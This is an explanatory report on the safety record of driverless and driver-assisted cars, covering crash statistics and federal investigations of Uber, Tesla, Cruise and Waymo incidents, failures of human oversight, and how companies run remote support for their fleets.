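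Waymo also pools data from every software version since the service began. It defends this by saying that researchers pool different manufacturers' emergency braking systems in the same way, that recent miles dominate the total, and that splitting the data would leave too little in each part. Its successive releases offer a partial check. The reduction in serious crashes was 92% at 170 million miles, 94% at 220 million and 95% at 271 million, roughly what would result if the count had stayed at three throughout. So the fleet apparently drove its latest 100 million miles without adding a serious crash, where human drivers would have had about 20. Including older software therefore does not mask a recent decline in safety, unless recent serious crashes are uncounted because police reports are missing. The reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82% in all three releases.

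Crash rates also leave out some harms. They don't include a car illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone, or a stalled car delaying an ambulance. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining an incident in Austin in January 2026 in which a car illegally passed a school bus. Waymo also excludes collisions that its car helps to cause without being touched, because police records exclude such collisions for human drivers.

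The total number of injuries also depends on how much traffic robotaxis add. At 18% of the human injury rate, a robotaxi service could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injuries rose. But a robotaxi trip adds road risk if the passenger would otherwise have taken the train.

Waymo wrote the analysis and gains from a good result, but the methods have passed peer review, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. The law requires companies to report crashes, while Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. If it had overstated that mileage by a tenth, the injury reduction would fall only from 82% to 80%.

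### What outsiders found

Waymo raises the crash figures for human drivers to allow for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, instead removed the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would never have reported.

The three researchers started with 1,692 reports filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents, and excluding cases such as cars under manual control and collisions in car parks left 736. The researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, or 22%. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos.

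| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes that people would report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75%) |
| Crashes with a known injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68% to 89%) |
| Hitting the car in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower (63% to 98%) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower (65% lower to 3% higher) |

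The two studies support Waymo's claim well because they deal with unreported crashes in opposite ways and reach almost the same figure for injuries. The rate of all reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 3% above it in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on only two crashes. The rate of collisions with cyclists was no lower than for human drivers, but there were only three such collisions.

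Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, so the researchers checked their judgments by looking for signs of police involvement. They found them in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". The study is still a preprint and is not wholly independent. It uses Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers.

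The study describes one bias that favours robotaxis. Of the 64 Waymos, 31 were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Four-fifths of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with just over half of those with occupied cars. Waymo points out that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard. The reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty cars can't explain most of the difference.

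Insurance claims are another measure of safety, and they depend less on what people tell the police. Waymo's safety page reports two studies with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. Over 25 million miles, it had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of Waymo's advantage. But Waymo staff took part in both studies, and the larger one dates from 2024. An insurer's analysis of the 2025 and 2026 claims, done without Waymo, would be stronger evidence.

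The Understanding AI article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes of driverless Waymos, reported between August 2025 and March 2026, that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and someone hit it from a different direction in another 24. Only one crash involved a moving Waymo running into someone, a child near a school in Santa Monica, when the Waymo might plausibly have been partly at fault.

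These accounts come from Waymo, and a car hit from behind can still be at fault. In a few of the crashes, the Waymo may have braked for something that was not there or stopped where it should not have. A fleet that stops more often than other drivers expect will be hit from behind more often, which may partly explain why rear-end crashes have fallen by only half.

### Deaths

Driverless Waymos had been involved in three fatal crashes by late August 2026, according to *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026).

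- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
- In the Phoenix area in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where a passenger car hit him and drove off. This comes from the federal crash report, as described in the Arizona Daily Star's *Data* (2026).
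- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a man who had walked into the road. Police say he fell into the next lane, where a Waymo hit him. Waymo says he struck the left rear of its car, which had slowed to about 5 mph. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* gives both versions.

The Dallas crash happened after the June cut-off and outside the five areas, so the count for the 271.3 million miles is two. The table shows the highest rate that each count leaves open, at 95% confidence:

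| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |

To be comparable with Waymo's rate, a human rate has to count vehicles involved in fatal crashes on surface streets. The national death rate counts people killed, and includes freeways and country roads. Teoh and colleagues list 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles in Waymo's cities between 2021 and 2024. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, just below Waymo's upper limit of 2.32.

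At the human rate, Waymo would have had about six fatal crashes. An equally dangerous fleet would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the evidence that Waymo has a lower rate is suggestive but just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The result also depends on which human rate is used for comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slow streets are probably less deadly. If human drivers had a rate of 1.5 on the streets Waymo uses, an equally dangerous fleet would have two or fewer fatal crashes 23% of the time. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report deaths separately.

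Waymo will soon pass 275 million miles in these five areas, if it has not already. If nobody had died over that distance, the zero-failure formula would show that the fleet's death rate was no higher than the American rate of 2013. It would not show that the fleet was safer than average, and the result would apply only to the roads the fleet had used. A test planned to allow two fatal crashes would need about 578 million miles for the same comparison. The formula also assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo's software and cities have both changed.

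The 95% reduction in serious crashes also cannot be assumed to apply to deaths. If it did, the expected number of fatal crashes for the fleet would be about 0.3, and the chance of two or more would be about 4%. A likely explanation is that careful driving prevents many ordinary crashes but cannot stop a speeding car from hitting a queue of traffic. Two deaths are too few to be sure, and another would change the figures noticeably. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that a crash involving two Waymos on 16 November 2026 left one person with life-threatening injuries.

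### Fleets with people still aboard

No other company's record supports a comparison like this. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that ended its driverless service in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable, while Waymo had 17 up to the end of that year. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can say which fleet crashed more often per mile.

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with safety monitors, employees who rode in the car and could stop it. The company has since run some cars without monitors. According to Understanding AI, Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none between August and the following spring, but it redacts almost all the important details from its reports. Readers therefore can't tell whether a monitor stepped in or what the car had been doing.

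The count of miles driven by the software alone starts at zero once the monitor leaves. Waymo's Austin benchmark for human drivers is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a fleet needs about 920,000 miles without an injury crash to show, at 95% confidence, that it does no worse than human drivers. Ten months without an injury would therefore be strong evidence over five million miles but very weak evidence over 100,000. Tesla could settle how strong its own record is by publishing its mileage with and without monitors and the details of each crash.

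Even Waymo's data are not enough to measure what difference a safety driver makes. The IIHS researchers judged 25 crashes of supervised Waymos to be reportable, but the company publishes mileage only for cars without a safety driver, so the crash rate of the supervised cars can't be calculated.

For private cars with Level 2 driver assistance, the evidence of a safety benefit is weak. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes beyond those that simpler features such as automatic braking already prevented. Those were older systems, so the finding may not hold for the newest ones. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS still warns of inattention and misplaced trust among Level 2 drivers.

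Manufacturers sometimes compare crashes per mile with the system on against a national average, which can show a benefit where none exists. Suppose people crash once per million miles on freeways and four times per million in cities, and drive equally far in both places. Their average is 2.5 crashes per million miles. If they use a Level 2 system only on freeways and it has no effect, its crash rate will be one per million, 60% below their average. Insurers avoid this problem by comparing all claims for cars that have the system with all claims for similar cars that lack it. However, this method can miss a real effect if owners seldom turn the system on.

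Individual crashes are also hard to interpret. In October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man crossing a freeway at night in Vallejo, California. The driver told police that the car was in self-driving mode. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026), the dashboard video shows the car braking and swerving left. The preliminary police account doesn't establish whether the driver or the software did this, or whether an attentive driver would have seen the man sooner.

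### Disengagements

For years, the only regular public data on most test fleets came from the disengagement reports that California required. People ranked companies by miles per disengagement, as if that measured safety.

The ranking is flawed partly because disengagements depend on the safety driver as much as on the software. Suppose two companies have identical software that would cause a collision once every 100,000 miles. One tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, which happens every 1,000 miles. The other tells them to take over only when they must, which happens every 20,000 miles. The second company looks twenty times better, although its drivers leave themselves less time to prevent a crash.

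The disengagement count also depends on where a company tests. Miles on empty suburban roads produce few disengagements and teach engineers little, so a developer that seeks out difficult junctions ranks worse even though its testing is more useful. Publishing the ranking gives managers a reason to choose easier roads or discourage cautious takeovers.

A disengagement also doesn't show whether, without the takeover, the car would have hit a cyclist or waited harmlessly behind a delivery van. Engineers estimate this by replaying the situation in simulation without the takeover, and the result depends on how well they have modelled the cyclist. If they estimate that one takeover in 200 prevented a collision, a company with 1,000 takeovers can infer that its software would have caused about five collisions. Those five are useful safety evidence, but California's old reports did not identify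 them.

The count of takeovers stops when the safety driver leaves. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so its errors appear as crashes, near misses or cars stopped in the road. California's replacement count, which covers takeovers forced by a malfunction, is also limited to the testing stage. It can miss the most important error, in which software that is working normally drives the car towards something it has not recognised and registers no uncertainty.

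## Accident investigations: how oversight failed in particular cases

Counts of crashes and takeovers show how often something went wrong, but finding out why takes an investigation. In the United States, two federal agencies do most of this work for automated cars. The NTSB reconstructs an accident, states its probable cause and recommends changes, but cannot order anyone to make them. NHTSA looks for safety defects and can press a manufacturer into a recall. When the defect is in software, a recall is largely a legal notice describing the fault and the remedy. The company updates the cars' software over the air, and may do so before it files the notice.

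### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system (ADS) was on its second lap of a test route in Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the last seconds:

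| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The safety driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The ADS first detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | The ADS also classifies her as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicts her path correctly |
| 1.2 seconds | The ADS determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 second | The safety driver looks up |
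| 0.02 seconds | The safety driver starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time. According to *Blind Spot*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, the software failed because it restarted its tracking each time it reclassified her, so it never registered that she was moving into the car's path.

Uber's engineers had found the car's emergency manoeuvres erratic, so they had also restricted its braking and left emergencies to the safety driver. If the ADS could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, it would not brake hard just to soften the impact. It also waited a second before acting, which gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to intervene. The ADS warned the driver and began to slow the car gently about 0.2 seconds before impact.

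A rough calculation shows how much the braking design raised the impact speed. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 40 mph, about 21 metres from Herzberg. If it had begun braking at 7 m/s² three-tenths of a second later, it would have hit her at about 22 mph, a speed at which most pedestrians survive. Volvo had built its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking into the car, but Uber's design switched both off while the ADS was driving.

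All of this made the safety driver the only protection in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show. Tempe police calculated that she had looked down for almost 7 of the 22 minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard.

Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, while Cruise still used two. Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. A camera filmed the driver on every trip, so managers could have discovered that she was looking away, but they rarely checked the recordings.

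The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. That ranking is open to dispute, because the NTSB itself calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and a company that relies on one person to watch a screen and a road for hours should expect it. The criminal outcomes matched this ranking. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

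Uber later put a second person back in each car, monitored the operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking available. It told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That result is weak evidence of a general improvement, because the engineers already knew the details of the crash when they changed the software.

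The NTSB asked NHTSA to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. It asked Arizona to require a plan for dealing with inattentive safety drivers. Arizona had no safety-focused approval process when Herzberg died, and still had none when the NTSB finished its report 20 months later.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, steered out of its lane on a freeway in Mountain View, California. It sped up to about 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. He did not brake or steer, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. It also found that Tesla's driver monitoring was ineffective.

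NHTSA then investigated whether such crashes formed a pattern. It opened the investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot had run into vehicles at emergency scenes, and closed it in April 2024 after reviewing 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. Those crashes killed 14 people. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of these for at least ten. Drivers in takeover experiments needed under three seconds on average, so most of these drivers had enough time to take over but did not use it.

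NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak for a system that allowed drivers to do so little. The agency did not know how many miles people drove with Autopilot on, so its findings explain how these crashes happened but do not show whether Autopilot makes crashes more or less frequent.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The new software made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering off the freeway, and suspended the feature for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Updated cars had continued to crash, and the agency's own early tests had raised concerns. Part of the remedy was also easy for drivers to reverse and took effect only if owners opted in, which inattentive drivers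 are unlikely to do.

### Cruise and the missing part of the story

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it. She was seriously injured.

Engineers hired by Cruise found that its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car moved to pull over. That is a sensible response to a minor side impact, because it clears the lane and brings the car closer to what is usually meant by a minimal risk condition. But the car should have stayed still because a person was underneath it, and nobody was on board to check.

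The remaining human overseers were the officials who controlled Cruise's permits. The California DMV said that the video Cruise showed it the next day ended at the first stop, and that company staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video but had connection problems. Staff relied on the video to show the dragging, the most serious part, instead of pointing it out. More than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with regulators. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

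The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide within days. It recalled 950 cars to install software that would keep them stationary after a crash like this one. Cruise later admitted in a federal criminal case that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

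The collision alone might not have ended the service, since another driver had caused it. But an agency that relies on reports to supervise a fleet cannot decide whether the cars are safe to operate if the reports leave out what the cars did.

### School buses

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a driverless Waymo driving around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and said the car had passed close to children getting off the bus. The agency thought earlier incidents were likely, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

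After a software release dated 20 August 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on past the bus. The fault came from a feature designed to keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature had not caused this problem until the release changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users.

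Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that such events had become more frequent. The company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, decided on a recall on 2 December, and filed it for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

Austin's school district had counted 20 violations by 1 December, the latest of them after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In one Austin case, the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

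On 20 November, the district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it would comply. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused. The district was responsible for the children but had no power to impose this simple, temporary measure.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

In the next case, a human did have power over the car. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

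The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The software had made the right decision, and the human agent's wrong answer reversed it. The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's error. The picture may have been unclear, or the agent may have hurried or inferred from passing traffic that the bus was not loading. Each cause would call for a different remedy. Waymo could also limit the effect of a single answer, for example by keeping the car stationary until its own sensors and the agent agree that the signals are off. Cars would then sometimes wait unnecessarily behind a parked bus, but that delay is minor compared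 with hitting a child.

The November software update could not have prevented this incident, because it corrected how the car ranked its priorities, and a person made the January error. The update's success therefore has to be judged separately from the total number of buses passed.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, notes that the public version hides the total.

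Most of the incidents happened after the update, so the problem continued, but the update may still have made violations less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and NHTSA's investigation ran for almost a year after that. Even a much lower rate could have produced most of the incidents over the longer period. To judge the update, the agency needs to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered before and after it, and what caused each violation. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to report the violation.

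### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025, and within a year its cars were driving into roadworks. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to June, and later accounts supply the rest:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, Waymos pass ramp-closure signs and enter closed sections of freeway |
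| 18 May | Seven Waymos drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving, as it had done for a time in April |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving with new software |
| 5 November | Three Waymos enter an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A Waymo tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
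| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

Waymo attributed the first 13 entries to cars either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second fault resembles the one in the school-bus recall, because in both the software put a reasonable aim, such as keeping out of a bus's way, above a more important one. A car with this fault may never ask for remote help.

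The June update made cars better at recognising construction zones and slowed them down when they might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. But cars kept entering them. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an enthusiast site's account of the later filings, lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

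The 13 entries in spring happened within 38 days and the 11 incidents in autumn within 40, so the problem looks about as common per day as before. The rate per mile may have changed, but only Waymo knows how far its cars drove on freeways in each period. If that mileage had tripled, the rate would have fallen by more than two-thirds. The entries are also not independent evidence, because cars with closely related software can misread the same row of cones one after another.

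The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless freeway service without waiting for a failure rate. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the DMV called the service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because people work on foot in construction zones. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the DMV also wants evidence that the cars can handle emergency vehicles. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in other states too, although the DMV has no authority there. It still tests on freeways with safety drivers, who are again responsible for catching this error.

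The passengers noticed the danger but could do little about it. Elliot Slade told CBS News that in May, while riding in a Waymo, he saw construction signs and police lights as the car sped up.

### Police officers and emergency scenes

Police and firefighters control traffic with gestures, flares and the position of their vehicles. Drivers must obey these signals even when they contradict the usual rules. During a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which patrol cars held traffic back by driving slowly ahead of it, an officer had to swerve in front of a Waymo to make it slow down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

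One of the November recalls concerns a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies reports that a Waymo stopped when an officer signalled to it. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the Waymo moved forward into another vehicle. A human driver would normally remember the instruction and wait for a new one. Waymo finished updating its software to address this on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other recall covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed that recall.

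In a letter dated 8 July 2026, NHTSA had already warned the whole industry that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency services. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases" and asked developers for solutions by the end of July, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026). The letter named no companies and set no specific penalties.

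Morrison had good reason to reject the label, because a fleet that drives millions of miles can encounter every week a scene that an ordinary driver meets once in several years. But without a count of incidents or of emergency scenes encountered, nobody can say which company performs worst or whether any is improving.

### Four kinds of failure

People often respond to such cases by asking for more human oversight. Whether that would help depends on how the existing oversight failed:

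| Kind of failure | Example | A remedy that could help | A remedy that would miss the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: the person assigned to watch is not watching | The safety driver in Tempe | A second person, live monitoring, automatic braking | Clearer written instructions |
| Information: the person deciding has a false or incomplete picture, or misreads it | The remote agent who answered "No" | Better images, agreement between two sources before the car moves | Checking that the agent is awake |
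| Authority: someone sees the danger but cannot make the car or company respond | Austin's school district | A legal power to suspend service at certain times or places | More remote agents |
| Organisation: a company or agency fails to look for errors or act on them | Uber's unwatched recordings | Outside audits, a safety manager who can stop testing | Punishing the individual driver |

Most of the cases involve more than one of these failures. In Tempe, the safety driver was not paying attention, but the ADS had also tracked an object ahead for more than five seconds before it sounded a warning. An earlier warning might have made her look up. But a system set to warn earlier might also have sounded so often for harmless objects that she learned to ignore it. Only tests of how often it sounded could show which was more likely.

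Authority failures are easy to overlook because no particular person made a mistake. The officer on Interstate 280 was alert, well informed and legally entitled to control the traffic, but the car did not recognise what he was doing. California's new rules on avoidance areas give officials a direct way to clear robotaxis from an area, which would help with planned closures and large emergencies, but not when an officer has just stepped into a junction and raised a hand.

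Organisational failures let the other failures continue. Uber could have discovered from its own videos that its driver was distracted, and Cruise's staff knew what the DMV needed to hear. Waymo's record is better in this respect, since its monitoring found the school-bus fault within weeks and its filings describe the errors in detail. But it kept operating around schools despite the district's request, and it returned to freeways in June with a remedy that proved inadequate.

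### How the cases fit with a low injury rate

A single well-documented case can prove that a type of failure is possible. The January 2026 incident in Austin showed that remote assistance can make a cautious car less safe, however rare such errors are. Investigators can also trace a fault to its cause, which helps engineers repair it and find similar ones.

Calculating a failure rate requires counting the occasions on which nothing went wrong as well as the failures. The cases that come to light are also not a fair sample. The bus that the Waymo passed on 12 January carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, so Austin could document violations that a district without cameras would miss. Human drivers pass stopped buses too, and five other vehicles did so that morning. Waymo believes that its updated cars do better than people in this respect, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees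 to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but testing that claim would require the number of violations per stopped bus for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

These incidents are compatible with Waymo's low injury rate on surface streets, because illegally passing a school bus seldom injures anyone. If one illegal pass in 2,000 injured a child (an invented figure), the 20 violations reported in Austin and the 6 reported in Atlanta would cause 0.013 injuries on average, too few to notice among the roughly 180 injury crashes in Waymo's record. A hundred times as many violations would cause 1.3 on average. An injury count can therefore look excellent for years while the software still has a fault that becomes more dangerous as the fleet grows.

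The published comparison excludes freeways, so it offers even less reassurance about them. A collision with a construction worker at freeway speed would probably be fatal, and a regulator would have to let several happen before it could reliably estimate how often they occur. The DMV instead acted on a known fault that had recurred after an attempted repair. That was reasonable even though nobody had been hurt and Waymo's cars may still be safer, on average, than the human drivers around them.

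## Remote support for driverless fleets

The agent in Michigan who misjudged a school bus was one of a small number of people who help driverless cars remotely. On an ordinary day, a few dozen of them can support thousands of cars, because each car seldom needs help and most questions can be answered quickly. The arrangement works much less well when many cars need help at once, as happened in San Francisco twice within seven months.

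### One request from start to finish

The robotaxi in the earlier example has stopped behind a broken-down van and cannot determine whether to cross the centre line. In letters to Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, and six other American companies gave broadly similar accounts of what happens next.

The car sends camera images and a question or proposed path to an operations centre. At Waymo, software passes the request to an available agent whom the company has certified for that kind of question. The automated driving system (ADS) keeps working on the problem, and Waymo says the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. If the problem remains, the agent approves the proposed path or suggests another.

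The ADS then checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect, and follows, delays or rejects it. In a 2024 Waymo video, a car waits for a cyclist to pass before taking the route an agent has proposed. The agent then returns to the pool, and the company keeps a record of the exchange. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the company may send a crew to the car.

The final check by the ADS protects against collisions better than against factual errors by the remote agent. Its sensors can detect a cyclist in the path whatever the agent says. But when the ADS cannot tell whether a school bus is loading and requests help, it may lack the information to reject a wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Markey's office, reports that all seven companies claimed their systems would ignore dangerous advice, and cites the Austin school-bus case as a reason for doubt.

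### Monitoring, assistance, intervention and remote driving

Remote staff can have very different powers over a car:

| Kind of support | What the distant person does | Who drives | Effect of a half-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watches the vehicle, its passengers or its load | ADS | Usually none |
| Assistance | Answers a question or suggests a path | ADS | Small if the car is standing still |
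| Intervention | Tells the ADS to begin, change or stop a manoeuvre | ADS | Serious if the instruction is urgent |
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes or accelerates | The distant person | The car travels 7 metres at 50 km/h |

Countries define remote intervention differently. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) explains that, under French law, it includes approving a manoeuvre that the system has proposed. Australia's National Transport Commission classes the same act as assistance. According to the French paper, an operator's instruction can override the system's choice without making the operator the driver.

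France requires the operator to hold a licence for the type of vehicle. The Australian paper proposes making the company behind the ADS responsible for remote operation, even when a contractor supplies the staff. It also proposes requiring the staff to work in Australia, partly because regulators have few powers to inspect offices abroad.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* summarises a proposal that regulators define monitoring, assistance and intervention in the second version of the UN rules and state which of them the rules cover. The text under discussion mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination". The proposal offered definitions for a meeting in July 2026. Until regulators agree on definitions, a company can describe the same function as assistance in one country and intervention in another, and assessors may ask for different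 evidence.

Companies also use tools that come close to remote driving. Tesla lets staff take direct control as a last resort, starting from a standstill and driving at no more than 10 mph. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. It says nobody has used the tool outside training. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the important question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. That is a better test than whether the work is called remote driving, because an assistant who gives the car a wrong answer can do as much harm as one who steers it wrongly.

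### Why delay matters most for remote driving

Remote driving is delayed twice, once when video travels to the driver and again when commands travel back to the car. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. If someone abroad drove a car over that connection, about half a second would pass between an event and the car's response, even if the driver reacted instantly. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the car would travel just over two metres in that time.

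Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a similar limit for remote assistance, but it still treats the longer delay from Waymo's overseas centres as a safety risk.

An extra tenth of a second of network delay seems to matter little for a car waiting behind a van, because the remote agent needs several seconds to study the images and respond. The answer can still go out of date while the agent is thinking, so the car must check the road again before moving. If every agent is busy, the car may wait for minutes, however fast the connection.

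### What the companies disclose

The letters, and the companies' later replies to the senator's staff, give the most detailed public comparison of remote support:

| Company | Where remote staff work | Driving licence | Working hours | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | American | 12-hour shifts | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | American | 7¾-hour shifts | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 |
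| Motional | Nevada | American, with a few exceptions for disability | Not given | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | American | Not given | 200 ms |
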